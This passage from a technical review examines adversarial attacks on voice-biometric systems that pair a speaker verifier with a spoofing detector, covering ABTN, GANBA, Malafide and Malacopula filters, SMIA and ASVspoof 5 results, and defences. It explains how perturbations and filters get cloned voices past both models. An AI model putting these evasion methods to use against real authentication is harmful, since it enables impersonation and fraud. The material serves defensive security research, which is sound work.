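Suppose a value has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on unaltered recordings, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5 on altered ones. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.37, so a typical unaltered value of 2 is normalized to −0.37 instead of 0. If the later layers train on such mixtures but the test recordings are all unaltered, the statistics no longer match.

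Wang and Hansen solve this with a method that Xie and colleagues developed for image classifiers. The network has two copies of each normalisation layer, a main one for unaltered batches and an auxiliary one for adversarial batches. Both kinds of batch share all other parameters.

1. Draw a batch, and run the PGD steps through the auxiliary layers.
2. Replace the altered live recordings with their originals.
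3. Compute the loss on the original batch through the main layers, and on the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones.
4. Add the two losses and update the shared parameters.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the detector uses only the main ones.

The system reached an EER of 0.87%, pooled over all the spoofs in the evaluation data, and a min t-DCF of 0.0277. Adversarial examples can explain only part of this result, because Wang and Hansen also added attention modules, which give more weight to informative parts of the signal, a loss that pushes the two classes further apart, and another that simulates new spoofs by holding out one kind of spoof in each batch. Other detectors have reached a low EER on these data without adversarial examples. AASIST, which has only 0.3 million parameters, has an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 data in Cui and colleagues' comparison,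 and several detectors built on large pretrained speech networks are below 0.25%.

The 0.87% EER was measured on recordings without adversarial perturbations, and the design gives no particular reason to expect robustness to them. In service, the detector passes a perturbed spoof through the main normalisation layers, whose statistics come from unaltered speech. It no longer uses the layers that processed perturbed spoofs during training.

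## Attacks that pass both models, and training against them

To get into a cascade, an attacker has to pass both models with the same recording. The attacker usually starts from a clone of the customer's voice, $X$, and looks for one perturbation that satisfies the verifier and the detector. In their survey, Kamel and colleagues write this problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_v(X+\delta) + \lambda\,L_d(X+\delta).$$

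The verifier loss $L_v$ is low when the recording matches the claimed speaker, and the detector loss $L_d$ is low when the recording seems live. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $L_d$ counts.

Success rates against each model separately give only a rough estimate of how often one recording passes both. Suppose 80 of 100 altered recordings pass the detector and 80 pass the verifier. The number that pass both is 80 if the models reject the same 20 recordings, 60 if they reject entirely different ones, and about 64 if the outcomes are independent, as the tandem detection cost assumes.

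The range from 60% to 80% holds only if both rates come from the same recordings. Many papers attack each model separately, so the attacker can tailor one set of recordings to the verifier and another to the detector. The share that passes both models can then be far below 60%.

### When the two losses conflict

Let $g_v$ and $g_d$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the recording. A small step of size $\eta$ against the combined gradient changes the losses by about

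$$\Delta L_v \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_v\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_v\cdot g_d\big), \qquad \Delta L_d \approx -\eta\,\big(\lambda\lVert g_d\rVert^2 + g_v\cdot g_d\big).$$

If $g_v \cdot g_d$ is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the part of the step that lowers one loss raises the other, so the result depends on $\lambda$. For example, suppose $g_v$ has length 1, $g_d$ has length 2, and their product is −0.6. The verifier loss falls only if $\lambda$ is below 1.67, and the detector loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.15, so any weight between those values lowers both. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the product is −2. The verifier loss then falls only if $\lambda < 0.5$ and the detector loss only if $\lambda > 0.5$, so no weight lowers both.

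A low total loss doesn't guarantee that a recording passes both models. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and each model accepts a recording when its loss is below 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of one half. A recording with losses of 0.60 and 0.60 passes both models with a total of 1.20. Another with losses of 0.05 and 0.90 has a lower total, 0.95, but one model rejects it.

Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, describe how fooling the detector can conflict with fooling the verifier. A perturbation optimised only against a detector removes traces of synthesis but isn't constrained to preserve the victim's voice, so the verifier may reject the result. They also argue that the two goals can coincide, because a synthesiser's flaws can make a clone sound less like a live person and less like the victim. Repairing those flaws then helps the clone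 pass both models.

### A network that alters spoofed speech

When Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado wrote *Adversarial Transformation of Spoofing Attacks for Voice Biometrics* (2022), they knew of no earlier study that had tested a complete cascade against adversarially altered spoofs. They trained a small convolutional network, the adversarial biometrics transformation network (ABTN), that converts any spoofed spectrum into an altered one in a single pass, whereas FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every recording. They kept the verifier and the detector fixed while training ABTN.

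With white-box access, ABTN minimises

$$L = \lVert r_\alpha(s) - \tilde{s} \rVert_2 + \beta\,\lVert e - \tilde{e} \rVert_2.$$

Here $s$ and $\tilde{s}$ are the detector's output probabilities before and after the alteration, and $e$ and $\tilde{e}$ are the corresponding speaker embeddings. The function $r_\alpha$ builds the attacker's target output. It replaces the bona fide probability with $\alpha$ times the largest output probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The experiments use $\alpha = 10$, which turns an output of 5% bona fide and 95% spoofed into a target of 91% bona fide and 9% spoofed.

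The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.001. The verifier could still have mattered substantially at this small value, because the distance between embeddings has no fixed upper limit, while the detector term cannot exceed 1.41.

The verifier term keeps the spoof's embedding where it was rather than pulling it towards the customer's. ABTN therefore needs only the spoof and no other recording of the customer. It also can't get a poor clone past a verifier that would have rejected it.

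In the black-box version, the attacker trains two student models on the system's acceptances and rejections. One imitates the detector. The other takes two embeddings and estimates the probability $P$ that they belong to the same speaker. ABTN then minimises

$$L = \lVert (1,0) - \tilde{s} \rVert_2 + \beta\,\big(1 - P(e,\tilde{e})\big),$$

where $(1,0)$ means certainly bona fide and $\tilde{s}$ now comes from the student detector.

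The experiments attacked an LCNN detector and a verifier that compares x-vectors, an older type of neural speaker embedding. The student detector had a different design, SENet50. The student verifier, however, seems to have used the same embeddings as the target, because the paper describes a single x-vector network with two alternative scoring methods on top. If so, the attacker had the unusual advantage of needing to imitate only the scoring.

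The table gives black-box results on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data as EERs in percent. The researchers altered only the spoofs, and the verifier's EER includes spoofed trials.

| Attack | Detector, synthetic and converted | Verifier, synthetic and converted | Joint, synthetic and converted | Detector, replay | Verifier, replay | Joint, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 31.10 | 20.13 | 4.77 | 18.62 | 13.37 |
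| FGSM, ε = 1 | 8.15 | 31.53 | 25.44 | 35.64 | 18.71 | 26.54 |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 7.02 | 31.46 | 25.37 | 44.42 | 18.83 | 26.77 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 2.01 | 30.11 | 14.13 | 1.02 | 17.61 | 11.82 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 0.00 | 19.46 | 2.45 | 0.00 | 11.37 | 11.79 |
| PGD, ε = 5 | 0.16 | 19.09 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 9.48 | 11.79 |
| ABTN | 35.19 | 31.52 | 39.15 | 95.17 | 18.87 | 36.63 |

ABTN nearly doubled the joint EER for synthetic and converted speech and almost tripled it for replay. The verifier's EER hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase in joint EER came from the detector. For replay, the min t-DCF rose from 0.1238 to 1.0000, the value for a dummy detector.

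Under attack, the verifier and detector together did worse than the verifier would have done alone. Their joint EER was 39.2% for synthetic and converted speech and 36.6% for replay, compared with 31.5% and 18.9% for the verifier alone. This is probably because the detector still rejected some live customers while letting most of the altered spoofs through.

Kamel and colleagues summarise these results as a rise in EER of 27 to 51 points, which is ABTN's lead over the best FGSM or PGD setting when measured on the detector alone. Its lead in joint EER was smaller, at 14 points for synthetic and converted speech and 10 for replay.

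### Why large FGSM perturbations backfired

At ε = 5, FGSM made the spoofs so easy to recognise that the detector's EER fell to 0%. FGSM moves almost every value in the spectrum by the full ε, whatever the sound, so at this size the spoofs no longer resemble live speech. Only the spoofs had this noise added, so a detector that gives such noisy recordings a low score will separate them perfectly from unaltered live speech. The gradient is also unreliable after such a long step, and it came from the student rather than the target.

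The noise also damaged the cloned voices, so the verifier rejected more of them and its EER on synthetic and converted speech fell from 31.1% to 19.5%. Liu and colleagues saw no such collapse in the detectors' EERs, perhaps because they also perturbed live speech, so the noise did not reveal which recordings were spoofed.

Large budgets also weakened the attack in the white-box tests, which is harder to explain. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 1 is also allowed at ε = 5, so a good search can't do worse with the larger budget against the model it attacks. PGD was not optimized against the verifier, which may have rejected some of the clones and so caused part of the fall in joint EER. Unless those rejections explain the whole fall, the search was poorly tuned, and ABTN's ten-point lead over the best white-box PGD setting partly reflects a weak baseline.

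### GANBA: training the attacker and the detector in turn

The same three researchers turned ABTN into a defence by letting the detector learn from the attack. GANBA alternates between two steps.

1. Hold the verifier and the detector fixed, and train the generator on spoofed speech with ABTN's losses.
2. Train the detector to separate live speech from spoofs, including the generator's output, with an ordinary classification loss.

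In the white-box version, the second step also trains the verifier's embedding network, but only on live speech. In the black-box version, the alternation involves the student models and the embedding network stays fixed, so the verifier never learns from altered speech in either version.

In the black-box version, the attacker also has to guess which model rejected a recording, because a cascade returns a single decision. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues attribute every rejection to the detector, reasoning that the generator barely changes the speaker embedding. But the verifier may have rejected a poor clone because the voice didn't match the target speaker's, in which case the student detector gets a wrong label.

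Alternation produced a stronger attack. With a SENet50 student, black-box GANBA raised the joint EER to 50.12% for synthetic and converted speech and 40.12% for replay, compared with 39.15% and 36.63% for ABTN. Using a student with the target's architecture raised GANBA's joint EER by only about three more points. Neither generator has a perturbation budget, so some of GANBA's advantage over ABTN could come from larger changes to the spectrum.

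The researchers compared two ways of using the attacks to defend the detector. In conventional adversarial training, the detector learns from a finished set of altered spoofs. The GANBA detector was instead trained in alternation with the generator. The table shows EERs in percent, with ε = 1 for FGSM and PGD.

| Detector | Spoofs altered by | Detector EER, synthetic and converted | Joint EER, synthetic and converted | Detector EER, replay | Joint EER, replay |
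|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 5.85 | 19.87 | 4.62 | 13.12 |
| Trained on FGSM spoofs | GANBA | 20.34 | 40.12 | 16.23 | 35.43 |
| Trained on PGD spoofs | PGD | 8.07 | 23.12 | 7.82 | 16.19 |
| Trained on PGD spoofs | GANBA | 17.65 | 38.39 | 15.03 | 34.32 |
| Trained on GANBA spoofs | GANBA | 5.45 | 19.66 | 4.37 | 12.48 |
| GANBA detector | FGSM | 4.12 | 17.74 | 3.21 | 11.16 |
| GANBA detector | PGD | 4.46 | 18.15 | 3.53 | 11.24 |
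| GANBA detector | GANBA | 4.75 | 18.53 | 3.68 | 11.36 |

Training on PGD examples gave little protection against GANBA, with a joint EER of 38.39% for synthetic and converted speech. Training on GANBA's own output lowered the EER to 19.66%, and the alternating version lowered it to 18.53%. Most of the benefit therefore came from including the generator's output in training. Alternation reduced the EER by about one more point, and the paper reports a single figure for each setting.

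Gomez-Alanis and colleagues also conclude that the GANBA detector is better at catching unaltered spoofs, with joint EER improving by 2.13 points for synthetic and converted speech and 1.96 points for replay. But both differences compare the original detector on unaltered spoofs with the GANBA detector on spoofs altered by FGSM (19.87% and 17.74% for synthetic and converted speech). The paper's tables contain no result for the GANBA detector on unaltered spoofs, so the claim is untested. Altered spoofs may well be easier for a detector trained to find alterations.

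The robustness results have a similar gap. The test attacks came from the SENet50 student and were the same kind the defences were trained on. Nobody trained a new student on the hardened detector's decisions and then used it to train a new generator, as a persistent attacker would. A network that alters every recording in a similar way may leave a recognisable trace, and the detector may have learned to detect that trace without becoming robust to other perturbations.

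### Attacks delivered as audio

ABTN and GANBA feed altered spectra directly into the verifier and the spoofing detector. Kassis and Hengartner argue that converting such spectra to audio weakens attacks on the detector more than attacks on the verifier, because the conversion adds the kind of artefacts that spoofing detectors learn to find. The joint EERs for ABTN and GANBA therefore probably overstate how often an impostor would get past both models.

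Kassis and Hengartner tested altered waveforms on cascades whose detectors resembled leading entries to the 2019 challenge. Their attacker had no access to the target models or their training data, and the recording had to contain the words the system requested and convince a human listener. The best black-box success rate was 93.57%. The attack also worked over a telephone network. The detectors they targeted predate those built on large pretrained speech networks, and Kamel and colleagues report that a later attack from Kassis and Hengartner's group was less effective against these newer detectors.

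In *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025) report the percentage of attacks that passed both models in each of several pairs. They started from spoofed speech in the ASVspoof 2019 data and new voice clones of 40 LibriSpeech speakers.

| Verifier | Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | LibriSpeech clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Vectors | RawNet2 | 97 | 100 |
| X-Vectors | RawGAT-ST | 93 | 100 |
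| X-Vectors | RawPC-Darts | 82 | 92.5 |
| DeepSpeaker | RawNet2 | 59 | 93.5 |
| DeepSpeaker | RawGAT-ST | 71 | 93.5 |
| DeepSpeaker | RawPC-Darts | 30 | 66.5 |

The paper's abstract gives an 82% success rate against combined systems, and the survey repeats it. That figure is for one pair of models on one dataset. On the same dataset, the success rates against the other pairs range from 30% to 97%.

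Testing the two models separately can be misleading, as the pair with the lowest rates shows. When each model was attacked alone, RawPC-Darts accepted 87% of the altered recordings and DeepSpeaker accepted 97.5%. If those rates described the same recordings, at least 84.5% would have passed both models, but only 30% did in the joint test on ASVspoof data. Kamel and colleagues say the rates for this pair are low because changes strong enough to fool RawPC-Darts also damage the speaker's voice. With X-Vectors as the verifier, the same detector let through 82%, so a cascade's resistance depends on how its two models combine as well as on how good the detector is.

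All of these rates assume that the system allows repeated attempts, since the attack adjusts the recording after each response and may try up to 300 times. Locking an account after a few failed logins would stop most such attacks. The paper also doesn't report how many of the clones would have passed unaltered, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the attack itself.

### Has anyone trained both models against joint attacks?

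No published experiment seems to have done this. GANBA comes closest, but it trains only the detector on altered speech. Kamel and colleagues suggest using their altered recordings to adversarially train the detector in future work.

Training both models would require an objective for the whole cascade. Let $p_v$ and $p_d$ be the probabilities with which the verifier and the detector accept a recording. If their product stands for the cascade's acceptance, the loss on an attack could be

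$$\min_{\theta_v,\,\theta_d}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, -\log\big(1 - p_v(X+\delta)\,p_d(X+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

together with an ordinary loss on unaltered trials, so that the models continue to accept customers. Suppose both probabilities are 0.9 on an altered clone. The product is 0.81 and the loss is 1.66. If training lowers $p_d$ to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.09 even though the verifier still accepts the clone.

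This suggests a good reason to leave the verifier unchanged in many cases. A cascade blocks an attack if either model rejects it. A good clone resembles the customer, so training the verifier to reject the clone could make it reject the customer too. The verifier needs protection when the clone is poor and the perturbation makes the verifier match it to the customer. ABTN and GANBA don't test that case because they keep the speaker embedding fixed.

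### Optimising the pair on ordinary spoofs

Researchers have trained the two models together for another purpose, to reject unaltered spoofs and live impostors with a single score. They call this task spoofing-robust automatic speaker verification (SASV). *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) treats the task as a choice between three classes: the target speaker, another live speaker and a spoof.

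Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, keep two separate branches and train the way they produce and combine scores. The speaker branch learns a weight for each number in the embedding before it computes the cosine. The spoofing branch is a small classifier. After calibration, both branches give log-likelihood ratios: $\ell_v$ measures how much better the recording fits the target than another speaker, and $\ell_d$ how much better it fits live speech from the target than a spoof. The final score is

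$$s = -\log\big[(1-\rho)\,e^{-\ell_v} + \rho\,e^{-\ell_d}\big],$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight of the spoofing branch.

The formula works like a soft version of a cascade. If $\rho = 0.5$, $\ell_v = 4$ and $\ell_d = -4$, the average of the two scores is 0, so the strong voice match cancels out the detector's low score. The formula gives −3.3, close to the lower of the two. An attacker who has already satisfied one branch therefore gains little by raising that branch's score further.

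The training loss combines an ordinary classification loss with a smooth version of the a-DCF, the weighted sum of error rates introduced with ASVspoof 5. The researchers used the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data to compare the result with the same formula applied to independently trained models.

| Training | Min a-DCF | a-DCF at a preset threshold | EER, live impostors | EER, spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
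| Separate | 0.251 | 0.251 | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Joint | 0.196 | 0.210 | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Joint training cut the EER for spoofs by about a third and almost doubled the EER for live impostors. Kurnaz and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which gives accepted spoofs twice the weight of accepted live impostors. The choice of detector mattered more than joint training. With the same verifier and joint training, replacing the small AASIST detector with a version built on a large pretrained network lowered the min a-DCF from 0.449 to 0.196.

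These results provide little evidence about resistance to adversarial perturbations. The training data contained only text-to-speech spoofs, none of them altered to fool the system. Seven of the 16 attacks in the evaluation data are adversarial, including Malafide filters, but the comparison pools them with the other nine. The large networks that compute the embeddings also stayed frozen during joint training, so if a perturbation changes the embeddings, the trained layers receive the altered versions as input. A follow-up, *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), compares frozen networks with fine-tuned ones under a joint objective.

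Another difficulty is that the two tasks interfere with each other during training, much as the two losses do for an attacker. Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026), in *ELEAT-SAGA*, deal with it by alternating. Each update goes at random to one part of the system:

- the detector layers train on live and spoofed speech while the speaker layers are frozen; or
- the speaker layers train on a larger collection of live speech while the detector layers are frozen.

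Some shared layers train in both cases. In use, the system multiplies the speaker embedding by the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, so a recording that seems spoofed contributes almost nothing to the match. During speaker updates, the multiplier is fixed at 1 because the detector had not trained on that collection, so its scores there would be unreliable.

On the 2019 logical-access data, the system reached an EER of 1.22% over live impostors and spoofs together, compared with 1.71% for a baseline that adds the two models' scores. The schedule resembles GANBA's, but no generator alters the spoofs between updates. The single output might even make a white-box attack simpler, because the attacker has one score to raise and no $\lambda$ to choose.

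## Adversarial filters, audible changes and the ASVspoof 5 results

Many changes that leave speech perfectly intelligible exceed the usual perturbation budgets by a wide margin. Suppose someone adds a faint echo, a copy of the recording that arrives 5 milliseconds late at 30% of the volume. At 16,000 samples per second, each new sample is

$$y[n] = x[n] + 0.3\,x[n-80].$$

Where the earlier sample is 0.5, the echo changes the output by 0.15, which is 75 times a budget of 0.002. If the echo counts as noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 10 dB, yet a listener would just think the speaker was in a different room.

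This echo is a simple linear filter, which computes each output sample as a weighted sum of nearby input samples. The weights are called taps, and in an adversarial filter an attacker chooses them to mislead a model. There is no particular reason to expect adversarial training within a small $\varepsilon$ to make a model resistant to such a filter. The Kenansville attack, which also changes recordings by far more than the usual budgets, defeated a PGD-trained speaker network almost completely.

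### Malafide: a linear filter for each synthesis method

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, designed a filter that makes spoofed speech pass the spoofing detector. Each speech synthesiser or voice converter leaves its own traces, so the attacker optimises one filter per spoofing method. For spoofed recordings $s_i$ from one method, the taps $m$ solve

$$\max_m \sum_i D(s_i * m),$$

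where $D$ is the detector's score, higher for speech that seems live, and $*$ is convolution, the weighted sum described above.

The optimisation starts close to a filter that changes nothing, with a central tap of 1 and small random values elsewhere. It filters a batch of spoofs, computes the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the taps, and adjusts the taps to raise the score. After each update, it resets the central tap to 1 so the original speech stays dominant. No $\varepsilon$ limits the other taps. The attacker controls the distortion mainly through the filter's length. A longer filter can remove more traces of synthesis but adds audible reverberation.

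A filter of 1,025 taps covers 64 milliseconds of sound and requires the attacker to find 1,025 numbers, compared with 64,000 for perturbing every sample separately in four seconds of speech. Once optimised, the filter works on new recordings from the same spoofing method and runs fast enough to use during a live call. One filter made against the RawNet2 detector cut frequencies near 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz. Panariello and colleagues believe RawNet2 uses these frequencies to detect spoofing. Three of them lie well below the 4–8 kHz band that F-SAT perturbs during training.

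The experiments used the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data. The researchers optimised the filters on half of the evaluation recordings and tested them on the other half. They attacked RawNet2, the related AASIST detector, and a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model that learned general features of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. The table gives the highest EER, in percent, across seven filter lengths.

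| Filter optimised against | Tested on AASIST | Tested on RawNet2 | Tested on the wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| AASIST | 13.87 | 23.93 | 3.63 |
| RawNet2 | 2.35 | 21.95 | 1.83 |
| The wav2vec 2.0 detector | 0.23 | 12.00 | 12.30 |

The self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 detector was much more resistant than AASIST to filters transferred from other detectors, which hardly affected it. It was only slightly more resistant to white-box filters, which are made for the detector under attack. These raised its EER to 12.3%, compared with 13.9% for AASIST.

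The wav2vec 2.0 detector's advantage was much clearer when the researchers combined each detector's score with a speaker verifier's. White-box filters of 257 taps raised the combined EER from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST and from 2.62% to 6.96% with RawNet2, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the wav2vec 2.0 detector. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling the larger model takes more distortion, which damages the cloned voice until the verifier rejects it. That is plausible, but the choice of filter length also favoured this detector. They chose 257 taps because that length did the most damage on average across the systems, but it did the least damage of the seven lengths to the wav2vec 2.0 detector alone, with an EER of 6.81%. The combined result might have been worse at 1,025 taps, the length that most damaged this detector's performance, unless the extra reverberation had made the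 verifier reject the clones.

Some filters made spoofs easier to detect. 1,025-tap AASIST filters lowered the wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER from 1.01% to 0.15%. Only the spoofs had gone through the filters, so the added reverberation probably helped to identify them. Large FGSM perturbations also helped to identify spoofs in the ABTN experiments.

### Malacopula: a nonlinear filter against the verifier

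Malafide relies on the clone to pass the verifier. Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, made the complementary attack, a filter that makes a clone sound more like the customer to the verifier. A linear filter can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies already present in the recording. Malacopula can also create new ones, because it raises the waveform to several powers before filtering it:

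$$mc(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x^k * (w \odot c_k).$$

Here $x^k$ raises every sample to the power $k$, $c_k$ holds the taps for that power, and $w$ is a triangular window that shrinks the taps towards both ends of the filter. The result is then scaled so that its largest sample has size 1. With $K=1$, the sum is an ordinary linear filter. The effect of a second power is easy to see on a pure tone:

$$\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\omega t).$$

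Squaring a 200 Hz tone produces a component at 400 Hz, and cubing it adds one at 600 Hz. The filter taps set the strength of each new component, which gives the attacker some control over the timbre of the voice.

The attacker optimises a separate filter for each combination of customer and spoofing method. For a speaker embedding network $g$, a spoof $x$ and a genuine recording $y$ of the customer, the aim is to minimise the cosine distance

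$$1 - \cos\big(g(MC(x)),\, g(y)\big),$$

where $MC$ is the filter with its final scaling. Unlike Malafide, the attack therefore needs some of the customer's speech.

Todisco and colleagues used three verifiers to test whether the attack transfers. They optimised the filters on CAM++, used ECAPA to choose the best version from the optimisation, and tested on ERes2Net, which they had not used in either step. The filtered spoofs raised the error of all three, most of all CAM++. Filtering made spoofs from some methods much more dangerous, but had less effect on some that already fooled the verifiers.

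Malacopula made the spoofs more effective against the verifier but much worse in sound quality. On an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings, from 1 to 5, unfiltered spoofs mostly scored around 3 or 4 and filtered ones between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected the filtered spoofs more easily for 11 of the 13 spoofing methods. In a cascade, using Malacopula alone would therefore often have hurt the attacker. But the researchers warned that the 2019 data consist of clean studio recordings, and that background or channel noise in ordinary recordings might hide the distortion, which resembles such noise.

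Engineers use the same kind of model, a sum of filtered powers called a generalised Hammerstein model, to simulate loudspeaker distortion. This distortion is one of the things that alter a recording in over-the-air playback. RawBoost, a common augmentation method for spoofing detectors, uses these models defensively, to randomly distort training recordings.

### How ASVspoof 5 included the filters

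The fifth ASVspoof challenge used both filters in a public test. Its speech comes from volunteers who read audiobooks at home, so the live recordings already contain varied noise and echoes. Wang and colleagues report that contributors built the spoofs in stages. One group synthesised the spoofs for the training set, and the organisers used these spoofs to train substitute verifiers and detectors. A second group then tuned its own synthesisers and voice converters by checking how well their output fooled those substitutes.

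The training and development sets contain eight spoofing methods each, and the evaluation set contains 16 others. Seven of the 16 are adversarial, and the training and development sets contain no adversarial recordings. According to Wang and colleagues, the organisers optimised the Malafide filters against an AASIST detector, which has the same design as one of the challenge's baselines, and the Malacopula filters against CAM++, which differs from the challenge's verifier.

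| Attack | Underlying spoof | Filter | Model the filter targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A18 | A17, multilingual speech synthesis | Malafide | Detector |
| A20 | A12, joined fragments of real speech | Malafide | Detector |
| A23 | A09, speech synthesis | Malafide | Detector |
| A27 | A26, voice conversion with the original background noise | Malacopula | Verifier |
| A31 | A22, speech synthesis | Malacopula | Verifier |
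| A32 | A25, voice conversion | Malacopula | Verifier |
| A30 | A18, which already includes Malafide | Malacopula | Both |

The organisers also passed many evaluation recordings, live and spoofed, through eleven kinds of compression or transmission. These included MP3, several telephone codecs, a simulated phone call and Encodec, a neural network that compresses audio. The organisers adjusted features such as peak loudness and the silence at the start and end of recordings to keep detectors from exploiting accidental differences between live and spoofed speech.

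The challenge had two tracks. Track 1 tested spoofing detectors alone and ranked them by minDCF, on which a detector that accepts everything scores 1. Track 2 tested complete systems and ranked them by the minimum a-DCF. In the closed condition of each track, entrants could use only the supplied training data, plus a collection of celebrity speech for the verifier in Track 2. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and self-supervised models, provided these did not overlap with the evaluation data.

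| Track and condition | Measure | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, closed | minDCF | 0.711 | 0.244 |
| Detection, closed | EER | 29.1% | 8.6% |
| Detection, open | minDCF | – | 0.075 |
| Detection, open | EER | – | 2.6% |
| Complete system, closed | Minimum a-DCF | 0.574 | 0.281 |
| Complete system, open | Minimum a-DCF | – | 0.076 |

AASIST was the best detection baseline, but it did far worse on ASVspoof 5 than on the 2019 data, where its EER was under 1%. Adding it to the organisers' verifier only reduced the minimum a-DCF from 0.687 to 0.681. All the best entries combined several models, and the winner of the open complete-system track used twelve detectors with one verifier.

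As in 2019, the minimum costs make some entries look better than they are. The organisers also computed the cost at a threshold of $-\log 1.90 \approx -0.64$, fixed in advance for scores that express log-likelihood ratios. At this threshold, the best open detector's cost rose from 0.075 to 1.000. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every recording passed, including the spoofs. The third-placed detector had calibrated scores, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138. Wang and colleagues later found that converting the winner's scores to log-odds greatly reduced the problem.

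### Results for each attack

The same analysis breaks down the results by attack for the better-performing half of the entries. In the closed condition, adding Malafide to A17 made the spoofs much harder to detect. Malacopula usually degraded detection less, and the winning detector had a lower error on A27 and A30 than on the spoofs without the filters. In Track 2, where the verifier also affects the results, A27 and A30 raised the median minimum a-DCF by more than 0.1 over the unfiltered spoofs.

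The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was A19, which has no adversarial filter. It comes from MaryTTS, an older synthesiser that joins fragments of real recordings, so it may contain few of the artefacts that detectors learn from modern neural synthesis. In the open condition, A19 was one of the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was A28, a publicly available voice cloner that is also unfiltered.

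Access to self-supervised models reduced the error on all kinds of attack and narrowed the gap between filtered and unfiltered spoofs, although adversarial attacks generally remained somewhat harder to detect. This is encouraging, but the challenge tested how well attacks transfer to other detectors, because the organisers had optimised the Malafide filters against AASIST. In the 2023 experiments, AASIST filters of the same length made spoofs easier for the wav2vec 2.0 detector to catch. The white-box EER of 12.3% in those experiments is a better guide to the threat from an attacker who optimises the filter against the detector in use, which the challenge did not test.

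In *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024) give a finer breakdown for an AASIST detector they retrained with added noise, echoes and compression. The next table compares its EERs (%) on spoofs with and without each filter.

| Comparison | Filter added | Uncompressed, before → after | All conditions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 → A18 | Malafide | 3.6 → 17.3 | 14.9 → 30.2 |
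| A18 → A30 | Malacopula | 17.3 → 31.5 | 30.2 → 41.2 |
| A22 → A31 | Malacopula | 2.6 → 8.6 | 12.7 → 19.3 |
| A25 → A32 | Malacopula | 8.0 → 16.1 | 24.8 → 27.7 |
| A26 → A27 | Malacopula | 15.5 → 12.3 | 30.0 → 23.8 |

Without compression, the two filters together raised the EER for one synthesiser's speech from 3.6% to 31.5%. Compression made this filtered speech (A30) even harder to detect. The EER was 34.6% with MP3, 48.3% with Encodec and 52.9% with Speex at telephone bandwidth, the last slightly worse than guessing.

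Malacopula raised this detector's error in three of the four comparisons, although nobody had optimised it against a detector. In the 2019 data, AASIST had detected most filtered spoofs more easily than unfiltered ones. The difference fits Todisco and colleagues' warning about clean recordings, because a distorted spoof stands out less when live speech contains noise and echoes. Training on noisy and reverberant speech may also have made the detector less sensitive to the filter's distortion.

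A20 had an EER of 43.9%, but this is weaker evidence of Malafide's effect. A20 is a filtered version of A12, which is in the development set, not the evaluation set, so the table has no unfiltered result to compare it with. A12 also joins fragments of real speech, as A19 does, and the detector's EER on A19 was 56.7% without any filter. Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, found A12 hard to separate from live speech.

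### A system that keeps spoofs and impostors apart

Later systems still find these attacks difficult. The three-class network in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* compares an enrolment recording with a test recording and gives each class its own output. After a correction for how common each class was in training, the outputs $s_T$, $s_N$ and $s_S$ for targets, live impostors and spoofs combine into one score:

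$$s = s_T - \log\left(\frac{p_N}{p_N+p_S}\,e^{s_N} + \frac{p_S}{p_N+p_S}\,e^{s_S}\right).$$

With the challenge's assumed shares of 0.95% live impostors and 5% spoofs, the two weights are 0.16 and 0.84. If a clone gets $s_T=3$, $s_N=0$ and $s_S=5$, its score is −1.8. If a filter then lowers only $s_S$, to 2, the score rises to 1.1. Separate outputs make it clearer why the system rejected a recording, but they don't prevent an attacker from lowering the spoof output.

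The researchers compared the system with a single-score baseline that used the same speech network. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech with spoofs from 23 synthesisers, the system cut the minimum a-DCF from 0.238 to 0.130. On ASVspoof 5, it did slightly worse, at 0.603 against the baseline's 0.588. The scores of spoofed and live speech still overlapped, which the researchers trace to A19 and all seven adversarial attacks except A32. Overlap with target trials lets attackers in, but overlap with live impostors does no direct harm because the system should reject both.

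The error was much lower on the development data (0.213), which contains neither adversarial filters nor compressed speech, so the filters account for only part of the gap. Replacing the original network with a large wav2vec 2.0 model raised the error slightly on the development data, to 0.229, but greatly reduced it on the evaluation data, to 0.451. A developer choosing between the two networks by development score would have picked the one that coped worse with new attacks.

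### What the entrants trained on

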